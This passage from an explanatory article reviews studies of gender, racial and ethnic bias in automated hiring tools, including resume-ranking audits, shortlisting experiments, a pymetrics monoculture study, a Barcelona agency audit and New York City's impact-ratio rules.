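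Deleting the name from a French resume may not hide the candidate's gender from a model, because the wording can also reveal it. The freelance marketplace Malt built a public test with 4,019 invented freelancer profiles, which Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. For 669 profiles, they made a twin that differed only in pronouns, grammatical agreement and gendered job titles. They found disparities in languages with grammatical gender, and models of similar size differed markedly.

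Other 2026 tests use chat models, which can judge a resume directly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 chat models for a yes or no on the candidates in 24,024 pairs, where the two candidates differed only in having a Black or a white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved candidates with white names 2.1 percentage points more often. The newer models showed either no significant difference or a preference for Black names of up to 3.0 points. Unlike a count of tests, these figures show the size of the gap in selection rates. They also suggest that the 2024 embedding results may not describe current models, although chat models and embedding models do different jobs.

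The choice of task also matters. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models to estimate salaries for identical work histories. The estimates were 1% to 3% higher on average for the men's versions. Part of the gap came from the name, title and pronouns, and part from words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A test that changes only names would miss the effect of those words.

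*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared rating applications with ranking them. None of its 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage remained significant after correction for the number of tests, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). The choice between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as the candidates' demographics did.

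### Are these the tools employers use?

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue that open models can approximate proprietary hiring tools because some vendors build on similar technology. Seshadri and colleagues based their set-up on interviews with companies that use language models for hiring, but can't give details because of confidentiality agreements. Both points make the tests relevant, but they don't show that a particular vendor's tool would give the same results.

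Vendors often train a general model further on their own data, which can change the ranking considerably. When Jouanneau and colleagues trained one model on Malt's past matches, the share of suitable people in its top ten rose from 55% to 72%. Further training might also change how the model responds to names. Yadav found that one training method seemed to increase the gap between men's and women's biographies, but the increase wasn't stable under other ways of processing the vectors. Another method made no significant difference.

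A vendor can also remove the name before the model sees the resume. Yashwant and colleagues' system first extracts the role, skills, education and similar fields, then ranks candidates on those. This should block most of a name's direct effect. Wilson and Caliskan warn that other clues remain, citing research in which women more often wrote "cared" or "volunteered" and men "repaired" or "competed".

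Similarity may be only one part of the final score. LinkedIn has also used the chance of a reply, and then re-ranked the results by gender. A name effect of 0.005 in the similarity score could be outweighed by the other parts, or it could determine the order of candidates who are otherwise tied.

Wilson and Caliskan, Seshadri and colleagues, and Keita and colleagues all used the same public collection of resumes, so the test pools are less varied than the number of studies suggests. The collection's uploader describes the resumes as examples from a resume-building site. The generated resumes have a different weakness, which is less varied wording. Malt's invented profiles used about 22,000 different words, compared with 33,000 in an equally large sample of real profiles. Similar texts tend to get similar scores, and when scores are close together, a small change in score can move a resume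 many places in the ranking. Seshadri and colleagues found less exclusion with the public resumes (25%) than with the generated ones (32%), and they suggest overlapping content as the reason.

An employer could run a more realistic test on its own applicants by changing one person's name at a time, leaving the rest of the pool unchanged, and recording how many places that person moved in the ranking. Repeating this with names from the person's own group would show how much of the movement was noise.

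## From a place in the ranking to a place on the shortlist

Moving a candidate up or down a list matters only if it changes whom people choose. Two experiments tested whether it does by showing people the same candidates in different orders. In both, a higher place improved a candidate's chances of being chosen, but changing a group's position in the list had a much smaller effect on its share of the shortlist.

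### Re-ranking freelancers

LinkedIn's online experiment didn't show whether re-ranking led recruiters to contact more women. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested LinkedIn's DetGreedy algorithm in a simulation where 1,079 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk acted as employers. Each saw three lists of ten freelancers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and chose four from each list in order of preference.

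Every list had seven men and three women. Participants saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's own order (which put most of the women in the lower half), in random order, or in a re-ranked order that put the women second, fourth and sixth. LinkedIn's published version of DetGreedy would have put them third, fifth and eighth, so this re-ranking was a stronger intervention. The table gives women's share of the choices.

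| Job | First choice, TaskRabbit's order | First choice, re-ranked | All four choices, TaskRabbit's order | All four choices, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking raised women's share of the top four places from 8% to 50%, but their share of the four candidates participants chose rose only from about 27% to 31%. Random ordering alone raised that share to 30%. All ten candidates fitted on one screen, so participants could easily compare reviews and experience without relying on position.

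Position mattered far more for the first choice. In the study's regression, a candidate ranked first had about nine times the odds of being a participant's first choice as one ranked tenth with the same visible record, but only twice the odds of being among the four.

Re-ranking helped women most when their records were similar to the men's. In the list where women had the better records, they already received nearly half the choices, and re-ranking made almost no difference.

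Participants' choices between men and women also depended on the job. Sühr and colleagues swapped the genders, giving three men the women's profiles and positions. In TaskRabbit's order, these men received 17% of first choices for moving jobs, compared with 10% for the women in the same positions. For shopping, the men received 16% and the women 21%. The researchers sampled participants' written explanations, and about one in eight of those participants said they had deliberately balanced men and women.

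### Ten jobs and three orderings

In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, published online in December 2025, Fabris, Rus and colleagues varied more of the context in which rankings are used and looked at ethnicity instead of gender. They paid 142 people in Europe, found through the research platform Prolific, to shortlist candidates for ten jobs each. The candidates were about equally suitable for half the jobs, such as driver and warehouse specialist, but some were much stronger than others for the rest, such as front-end developer and paediatric nurse.

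Each participant saw lists of either 10 or 20 candidates and had to choose either one or three. Some participants saw full profiles, while others saw summaries and had to click for details. Half read that an AI had selected the candidates from 100 applicants.

Half the candidates had European names, and half had names from countries such as Morocco, India and Nigeria. Among the non-Europeans, half looked like long-term residents, with European employers and schools, so they differed from the European candidates only in their names. The others looked like recent migrants who had worked and studied abroad, and they described their experience in less common terms, such as "line operator" for "factory operative".

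Other crowdworkers rated how well each profile fitted the job, without seeing names, employers or schools. The researchers then ordered the candidates in three ways. The fitness ordering put the highest-rated candidates first. The discriminatory ordering filled each place with the best remaining European 80% of the time and the best remaining non-European 20% of the time. The positive-action ordering reversed these percentages.

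Fabris and colleagues count more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes. But 142 people doing ten tasks each could produce at most 1,420 shortlists, containing about 2,840 choices. The total must therefore include an outcome for every candidate shown, whether or not they were shortlisted.

### Measuring exposure and outcomes separately

The study's exposure measure uses a geometric browsing model:

relative exposure difference = (Europeans' exposure − non-Europeans' exposure) ÷ (the sum of the two)

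Zero means equal exposure, and a positive value means Europeans get more. Suppose the discriminatory rule produces the order E E E E N E N N N N, where E is a European and N a non-European. The measure is 0.91 for a reader with g = 0.5 but only 0.24 for one with g = 0.9.

The main outcome measure compares the two groups' selection rates for the shortlist:

relative shortlisting gap = (European rate − non-European rate) ÷ (the higher of the two)

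If participants shortlist 20% of the Europeans and 15% of the non-Europeans, the gap is 0.25. A second outcome measure subtracts non-Europeans' share of the shortlist from Europeans' share. If the pool has equal numbers of both groups, Europeans would make up 57% of this shortlist and non-Europeans 43%, a difference of 0.14. Both measures are based on actual choices, so neither requires an assumption about how people read.

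### What made people choose from the top

If position made no difference and the order were random, half the choices would come from the lower half of the list. In the experiment, that share was always less than half.

| Conditions compared | Share of choices from the lower half | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates similar in fitness / varied | 31% / 18% | Below 0.0001 |
| Full profiles / summaries | 27% / 22% | 0.0007 |
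| 10 candidates / 20 candidates | 26% / 23% | 0.06 |
| Three choices / one choice | 26% / 23% | 0.07 |
| No mention of AI / AI selection mentioned | 25% / 24% | 0.4 |

These percentages are shares of all choices, not each candidate's chance of being chosen. If one person were chosen from a list of ten and the lower half had an 18% share, each person in that half would have about a 4% chance, compared with 16% for each person in the upper half. With a 31% share, the chances would be about 6% in the lower half and 14% in the upper half.

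Position bias explains only part of the difference between 31% and 18%. All three orderings depended at least partly on fitness, so someone who read every profile carefully and chose the best would also choose mostly from the top. This matters most when candidates differ a lot. The 31% is better evidence of position bias, because the researchers had designed those candidates to be equally suitable. Even among them, a candidate in the upper half was more than twice as likely to be chosen as one in the lower half. Ordering candidates randomly, as Sühr and colleagues did, would have separated the effects of position and merit more cleanly.

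If choices were proportional to exposure, a geometric reader of a ten-person list would need a g of about 0.85 to produce the 31% and 0.74 to produce the 18%. An auditor who used one value of g for every job would therefore get some of them wrong. A g of 0.5 would be far too low for lists this short, because it gives the lower half only 3% of the exposure.

People chose from further down when they were shown full profiles. The researchers had expected the opposite, because full profiles made the page longer. The result suggests that clicking was a bigger obstacle than scrolling.

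The effects of candidate list length and shortlist length are less certain. The differences in the table narrowly miss the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance, but both were significant when the researchers used the average rank of the chosen candidates.

Mentioning AI made no significant difference. Perhaps people assume that any list of candidates has a meaningful order. Most of the recruiters interviewed later thought the software had sorted the list by experience or matching skills, although nobody had told them so.

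### Equal exposure, unequal shortlists

Under the fitness ordering, Europeans and non-Europeans received almost equal exposure, but participants shortlisted non-Europeans at 88% of the European rate, a relative gap of 0.12. A tool that re-ranked candidates to equalise exposure would have had almost nothing to correct.

The other two orderings changed exposure a great deal. The researchers also divided the tasks into those with strong and weak position bias, according to how far down the list people chose candidates. (Their text swaps these labels, but the results make sense only if strong position bias means choosing from nearer the top.) The table gives the relative shortlisting gap, which is positive when it favours Europeans.

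| Tasks | Europeans ranked higher | Non-Europeans ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Strong position bias | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Weak position bias | 0.04 | 0.00 |

With strong position bias, ranking Europeans higher reduced non-Europeans' selection rate to 59% of the European rate. Ranking non-Europeans higher made the two rates nearly equal but didn't put non-Europeans ahead.

The 0.41 partly results from how the researchers divided the tasks. When Europeans occupy the top places, tasks in which people choose from the top tend to produce European shortlists. But the division can't explain the asymmetry, because it should also have favoured non-Europeans when they occupied the top places, and it didn't.

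The figures fit a simple sum in which non-Europeans start with a disadvantage of 0.2 in the tasks with strong position bias, and ranking one group higher shifts the gap by 0.2 in that group's favour. The gap would then be 0.4 when Europeans are ranked higher, 0.2 under the fitness ordering and zero when non-Europeans are ranked higher. The actual figures were 0.41, 0.19 and 0.02. On this reading, a high place helped both groups about equally, but for non-Europeans it only offset the initial disadvantage.

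What needs explaining, then, is why non-Europeans had this disadvantage when position bias was strong but hardly any when it was weak.

### A foreign name or a foreign career

Only the candidates who looked like recent migrants were at a disadvantage. Participants shortlisted 12% of them, compared with 17% of the Europeans and 18% of the long-term residents, who were non-Europeans with European careers. A foreign name alone therefore made no visible difference. Based on unrounded figures, the recent migrants' rate was 29% lower than the long-term residents' rate.

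Foreign employers and schools may not account for the whole 29%, because the recent migrants also described their experience in less common terms. The crowdworkers who rated the profiles couldn't see employers or schools, yet they gave the recent migrants an average of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for the long-term residents. Fabris and colleagues designed the two groups to be equally suitable, so they attribute this difference to the wording. The wording would also have lowered the recent migrants' places in the fitness ordering. Giving some candidates foreign employers and schools but standard wording would show how much each contributed.

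The wording might also help explain why the disadvantage was larger when position bias was strong. The tasks with strong bias probably included many of the jobs with varied candidates, since that condition had the largest effect on position. People looking for the best match in a varied pool have good reason to choose from the top, and they may also rely more on familiar job titles and skills.

### Attention discrimination

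Fabris and colleagues suggest a different explanation, *attention discrimination*, which means putting less effort into learning about candidates from a group one expects to be weaker. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Attention Discrimination*, set out the idea in an economic model. An employer starts with a belief about the average quality of a candidate's group, then decides how much effort to spend learning about the individual. The employer's estimate of the candidate is:

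(1 − a) × group average + a × individual information

Here a ranges from 0 to 1 and increases with the employer's attention. An employer who gives a candidate no attention judges the candidate entirely by the group average.

Suppose an employer believes that quality averages 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in both, and wants only people above 70. Suppose also that reading a resume reveals the person's exact quality. About 16% of group A would pass, compared with 2% of group B. If the gain from a successful candidate is the number of points by which they exceed 70, the expected gain from reading a resume is 0.83 points for group A and 0.08 for group B. If the effort of reading each resume is equivalent to half a point, the employer reads only group A's resumes and rejects everyone in group B, including the one in 44 who would have passed.

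The model predicts the opposite when employers accept most people. With a threshold of 40, employers benefit from reading group B's resumes to find the 16% who fall short, but they can accept group A's candidates unread. More attention therefore helps candidates in a selective market and harms them in an unselective one.

Bartoš and colleagues tested this in the Czech Republic by sending applications with a link to a resume or personal website and recording who opened it. Among 274 employers, 63% opened the resume when the applicant had a Czech-majority name and 47% when the name was Asian. Landlords, who invite a much larger share of applicants, showed the opposite pattern, which is good evidence for the model. They opened the website for 33% of applicants with majority names and 41% of those with minority names.

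Roma names fit it less well. Employers opened 66% of those resumes, about the same as for majority names, although they invited 8% of the Roma applicants and 14% of the majority applicants. That difference in invitations was not statistically significant. (This appears to be the Eastern European study that Li and colleagues cite for inattention to Roma-sounding names, but among these employers the difference was for Asian names.)

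Fabris and colleagues apply the idea to rankings. They suggest that a low rank and a foreign background both lower a recruiter's expectations of a candidate. When the shortlist has room for only one person, the recruiter considers only candidates who look very promising, which may exclude a foreign candidate even near the top of the ranking. When there is room for more people, or reading takes less effort, the recruiter considers more candidates carefully. This would explain why non-Europeans did worse when position bias was strong.

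The experiment offers only indirect support, because it measured whom participants chose, not whose profiles they read. A next step would be to compare how often people open each group's full profiles in the version with summaries. The summaries included the latest employer and degree, so participants could recognise many recent migrants before clicking.

Equal attention wouldn't rule out discrimination either. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) asked people to judge whether candidates had scored above a certain level on a maths and science test. The evaluators knew each candidate's gender and what share of the men and what share of the women in the pool had passed. They could also buy up to five imperfect clues about each candidate for five cents each.

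Evaluators bought no clues in nearly a quarter of cases, and the median was two. Someone weighing the odds correctly would always have bought at least three. Evaluators were wrong 25% of the time, compared with 16% when they had to look at all five clues.

They also relied too much on comparisons between men and women. When a group's pass rate was 60%, they were six percentage points more likely to judge its candidates above the bar if the other gender's pass rate was 40% than if it was also 60%. Coffman and colleagues argue that evaluators who read too little about every candidate can show this bias even if they give both groups the same attention. An employer who checked only whether recruiters opened women's and men's resumes equally often would miss the bias.

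### What the recruiters said

Fabris and colleagues also watched 12 recruiters think aloud while choosing from lists of ten candidates, then interviewed them. The recruiters' experience ranged from a handful of recruitment processes to more than 1,000. Most read from the top down. Some judged the rest of the list against the first strong candidate, which could make it harder for candidates further down to stand out.

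Several comments fit attention discrimination. Four recruiters said they would look for people already living near the company, and one of them described relocation as "a last resort". Another said they began with candidates from familiar or prestigious institutions. These habits determine which candidates recruiters look at first, and possibly which ones they look at at all.

Other comments fit ordinary discrimination just as well. Recruiters worried about candidates' language skills, their knowledge of local regulations and whether they would adapt to the organisation. A recruiter could read every profile in full and still mark foreign candidates down for these reasons. The interviews therefore support the claim that recruiters expect less from some foreign candidates, but they don't establish that recruiters read less of their profiles.

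Four of the 12 participants said neither the ranking nor candidates' demographics would affect their choice. Five stressed how much a high place helps a candidate, but the researchers had just shown them the discriminatory and positive-action lists and explained the difference. The participants had also volunteered through a training programme on algorithmic hiring, so they may have been more aware of bias than most recruiters.

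### From crowdworkers to recruiters

The main results come from crowdworkers who didn't have to work with the people they chose or answer to an employer. Real recruiters may care more about relocation and cultural fit, which could increase the disadvantage for foreign candidates. The finding that names alone made no difference is especially doubtful outside the experiment, because Czech employers invited 5% of applicants with Asian names, compared with 14% of those with majority names.

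The experiment measures how much people prefer the top of a list of 10 or 20, which is short enough to read in full. Fabris and colleagues note that corporate postings often attract more than 200 applicants, and recruiters who stop early never see many of them. Position therefore probably matters more in ordinary applicant screening.

The discriminatory and positive-action orderings were also much more extreme than most re-ranking in practice, and a smaller change in the order would probably affect the shortlist less. The researchers preregistered the position-bias part of the experiment, which makes those results somewhat more reliable than the later comparison of strong and weak position bias.

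They advise showing full profiles by default and delaying information such as names and schools. A direct comparison supports the first suggestion, at least as a way to get people to choose candidates from further down the ranking. It is less clear whether showing full profiles would also reduce the disadvantage for foreign candidates, because the link between weaker position bias and more balanced shortlists could have other causes, such as the type of job.

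### A balanced shortlist and an unbiased manager

Even when women and men have equal places on a shortlist, the next decision can undo part of the balance. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that this can happen even if the hiring manager is unbiased. They studied about 799,000 applications to eight American technology companies. The average job had 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the first screening and about seven passed the first interview.

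In their model, software gives every applicant a score and shortlists equal numbers of women and men. A manager then chooses the best people on the shortlist by the manager's own criteria, ignoring gender.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, and the software shortlists the top ten of each. If scores are distributed in the same way for both groups, the men on the shortlist will have higher scores on average, because they are the top 14% of the men, while the women are the top 33% of the women. What happens next depends on how closely the manager's scores correlate with the software's:

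- If the correlation is zero, the men's higher software scores give them no advantage with the manager, and women get half the places.
- If it is 0.43 and the manager chooses four of the 20, women get about 42% of the places on average.
- If it is 1, the manager chooses the same four people as without the balanced shortlist, and women's average share goes back to 30%.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the correlation from the companies' past decisions and found an average of 0.43. They then simulated equal shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those the manager chose. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%.

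In this model the manager judges women and men in the same way, so the fall in women's share from 50% to 41% doesn't come from the manager's bias. To test for bias, a company would have to compare women and men of similar strength on the shortlist. The balanced shortlist still helps women, whose share would have been 31% without the rule.

The 41% is a simulated result, not a record of whom these companies hired. The correlation comes from models that used resumes and job descriptions to predict screening and interview decisions. Managers may disagree with the software more or less than those models suggest because of what they learn in interviews. They might also respond differently once they know the shortlist has been balanced.

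Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose shortlisting women and men whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In simulations with the companies' data, this produced the highest share of women among those chosen, with little loss in the expected quality of hires. But software can make the two groups' expected ratings equal by adding stronger women or by leaving out stronger men, and a man left out for that reason might reasonably object.

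Matching the shortlist to the applicants' gender mix slightly reduced women's share of those chosen, because these companies had been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men.

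## Automated pass and reject recommendations in real hiring

In the shortlisting experiments, people saw every candidate and could choose any of them. In high-volume hiring, software often applies a cutoff first. Applicants above it go forward, and people may never look at the rest.

Two studies published in 2026 use records from real hiring. One covers a tool that recommended passing or rejecting applicants at 156 employers. The other follows candidates through a public employment agency in Barcelona, where analysts search a database and pick the shortlists themselves. Both studies use the impact ratio, which US regulators designed for pass-or-fail decisions. New York City also requires it for tools that score applicants, but it works much less well for scores.

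### A line instead of a list

A pass line works like a cut at k, except that it is usually a fixed score, so the number of people who pass varies from job to job. Applicants above the line get full attention and the rest get none, so a group's average exposure equals its selection rate. If 100 women and 100 men apply and the software passes 20 women and 30 men, women's average exposure is 0.2 and men's is 0.3.

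The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women here, it is 20% ÷ 30%, or 0.67. Women are half the applicants and 40% of those who pass, so their Skew is −0.22 and men's is 0.18. Raising e to women's Skew minus men's also gives 0.67.

Under the *four-fifths guideline*, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*, meaning that a procedure passes one group substantially less often than another. The guideline comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer can still show that the procedure is related to the job.

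The difference should also be statistically significant. Selection rates of 20% for women and 30% for men differ significantly with 200 people in each group (z is 2.3), but not with 100 (z is 1.6, below the usual minimum of 1.96).

The impact ratio is a poor measure of differences in rejection rates when most people pass. A tool that passes 99% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.91, well above 0.8, but it rejects people in the second group ten times as often.

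### One vendor, 1,746 positions

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. Software from one company, pymetrics, screened every application. The company supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to veto the research.

The pymetrics software assesses applicants using 12 or 16 online games instead of resumes. The games are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1. On the company's advice, the researchers treated scores above 0.5 as "recommend" and the rest as "do not recommend".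 Positions had an average of 2,404 applicants, and the models recommended an average of 58% of applicants per position.

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had earlier reported totals that also met the four-fifths guideline. But the guidelines apply to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested every position where enough applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference remained significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

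| | Applications recommended, all positions | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Women | 55.1% | 17 (1.8%) | 0.6% |
| Men | 55.7% | 1 (0.1%) | 0.02% |

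Totals across positions can hide a gap like this. Suppose there are ten positions, each with its own model and with 100 Black and 100 White applicants. Nine of the models recommend 58% of both groups, and the tenth recommends 30% of the Black applicants and 60% of the White ones. The impact ratio is 0.50 at the tenth position but 0.95 overall.

The 25.9% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with a disparity, not the share that failed because of one. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed, or about 7% of all the applications they sent. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320, or about 4%.

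Where there was adverse impact, it was usually large. The 11,513 missing recommendations come from 39,986 applications, so Black applicants' selection rate at these positions averaged 29 percentage points below that of the most successful group. The affected positions also drew nearly 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with roughly 200 for a typical position. This is partly because a significance test detects gaps more easily in large groups, so the count probably misses some positions with fewer applicants and equally large gaps.

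Chance can't explain much of the result. Comparing each group with the group that did best produces some false positives, because the highest of several rates is often high by luck. But only six positions had adverse impact on Hispanic applicants, and chance should have affected them about as much as Black applicants, because they sent almost as many applications.

About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to be too low. That is probably right for the number of people and positions affected, but the measured gaps could be too large or too small if applicants who stated their race differ from those who didn't. Many applicants were also outside the United States, where the four-fifths guideline has no legal force.

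Women and men passed at almost the same rate, which differs from the results of most of the resume-search audits. Unlike a resume ranking, a score based on games can't be affected by a name, a career gap or a choice of words. Pymetrics also tries to remove group differences from each model before using it. In a 2021 study that the company funded, Christo Wilson, who also worked on the job-board audits, and colleagues examined seven of its models and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A model can satisfy that constraint on the data used to build it and still produce a gap among the people who later apply. That might explain the racial disparities, but the new study can't test this without access to the models' development.

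### Rejected everywhere

Someone turned down by one employer can apply to another, but the second employer may use the same vendor. Among people who applied to four positions, 10%, or about 3,600 people, received no recommendation. The better-known figure is 4% for people who applied to exactly ten positions, but there were only 522 of them, so it describes about 21 people.

If decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% of people with four decisions would be rejected in all four, and about one in 6,000 people with ten decisions would be rejected in all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate and also found more people with no recommendations than independence would predict.

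Some of the overlap comes directly from how the system works. The company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad session counts against the applicant at every client during that time. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, and a shared model gives an applicant the same score at each employer.

Separate employers with good judgment would reject many of the same unsuitable people, so agreement between employers isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers compare their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, assuming that employers decided independently gave a good prediction of how many applicants were rejected everywhere. The comparison is weak, though, because real applicants differ a great deal, whereas the experimenters had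 made the invented ones about equally appealing, which left employers with no consistently weak applicants to agree on.

The study's simulation is more informative. It ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. But if people apply only to positions connected to their own by shared applicants, they need to submit 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with the ten they would need if the decisions were independent.

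### What employers did with the recommendations

The records end with the model's recommendation, so they don't show whom employers interviewed or hired, or whether anyone opened an application that the model did not recommend. Bommasani and colleagues assume that "do not recommend" amounts to a rejection, reasoning that nobody could read 2,404 applications. That assumption is reasonable for most of these positions.

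Some employers saw the results in three bands, sometimes coloured red, yellow and green, and others saw five. An employer with five bands could set the cutoff above 0.5, and the impact ratio at that cutoff might be quite different.

Employers probably did not give full attention to every applicant who passed. If 58% of 2,404 applicants pass, about 1,400 remain, and reading their profiles at a minute each would take about 23 hours. Employers must often have narrowed the group further, perhaps by starting with the highest score band. If Black applicants who passed also tended to have lower scores than White applicants who passed, the disparity in who was seen would be larger than the published ratios indicate.

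### Following candidates through an agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022 and include records of what happened after the software produced its output.

This is sourcing, with no automatic line. The audit divides the process into seven stages:

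1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and hires.

Comparing only the beginning and end of this process would suggest that women and men did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

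The shortlisting rates in the middle look different for better-paid and full-time jobs.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Pays €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Pays over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

The gap was also wide among candidates aged 46 to 55, with analysts shortlisting 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share fell significantly in three other sectors, rose in healthcare and didn't change significantly in the remaining fifteen.

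The process also put women forward for lower-paid jobs. The vacancies matched with women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men, and the figure for women was lower in 15 of the 20 sectors. An audit of rankings would not detect this, because it compares people within each list. Every list could have a Skew of zero while women appeared more often in the lists for lower-paid jobs.

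Other losses would be invisible for the same reason. People aged 55 and over are 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the records contain none. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody records which filters they use.

Galdón-Clavell couldn't check the ranking itself, because TalentClue keeps its matching method secret, even from the agency. The agency also doesn't know who was left out of a search. The drop between matching and shortlisting could therefore come from analysts' preferences, or it could arise because the ranking put women lower and analysts stopped reading early. The data also don't include candidates' skills and experience, which might explain part of the gap. For example, analysts shortlisted candidates with higher education about 40%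 less often than high-school graduates, and several of the higher-education groups were mostly women.

The results by country of origin are less reliable. Analysts shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates, 5.8% of those from other EU countries and 6.5% of those from outside the EU. But the audit lists 242 people in the last group and gives the share forwarded to employers as 0.077%, which would be less than one person. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates at under a third of the rate for men, but this finding is based on only 285 records and about ten shortlistings.

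The apparent equality in hiring also deserves some suspicion, because Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions. The audit's most reassuring number may therefore rest on incomplete records, which would make it one of the least reliable.

Finally, an audit's result depends on the year it covers. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. A lower overall rate shrinks a gap in percentage points even if women's rate relative to men's stays the same. But with equal numbers of women and men, the impact ratio would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.87, so women's relative position improved as well.

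### What New York City's auditors must calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 measures who moves forward after an employer uses a tool, so the natural figure for auditing Barcelona's system would be the shortlisting rate. Galdón-Clavell's argument that the system would have passed such an audit isn't quite right, because it relies on the overall hiring figures, which look equal. The law also probably wouldn't cover the system, because it protects people who have applied for a specific position. Other sourcing searches, including those on LinkedIn Recruiter, fall outside the law for the same reason.

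Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who describes a ranking as one input among several may therefore avoid these requirements.

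The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If a tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If it scores people, the auditor does the following:

1. Find the median score of all applicants in the sample.
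2. Calculate each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above the median.
3. Divide each scoring rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.

In the rule's example, a tool scores 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit". The share scoring above the median is 54.3% for men and 44.7% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

The rule covers rankings but doesn't require any measure of the order of candidates. Everyone above the median counts equally, so for a position with 2,404 applicants, first place and 1,202nd place are equivalent, although few recruiters read anywhere near that far down the list.

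To see how much this can hide, suppose 50 women and 50 men apply, and 25 of each score above the median. The lower half of the list is mixed. The last column assumes a geometric reader who views about 30 people on average.

| Order of the top 50 | Impact ratio under the rule | Women in the first 25 places | Women's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the men, then all the women | 1.00 | 0 | 33% |
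| Random, on average | 1.00 | 12.5 | 50% |
| All the women, then all the men | 1.00 | 25 | 67% |

Less extreme lists have the same problem. Suppose the scores in the rule's culture-fit example follow bell curves with the same spread for women and men. The ratio of 0.82 at the median would fall to 0.71 if the employer considered only the top 20%, and to 0.65 for the top 10%. A tool that appears to meet the four-fifths guideline would clearly fail it among the candidates recruiters are most likely to see.

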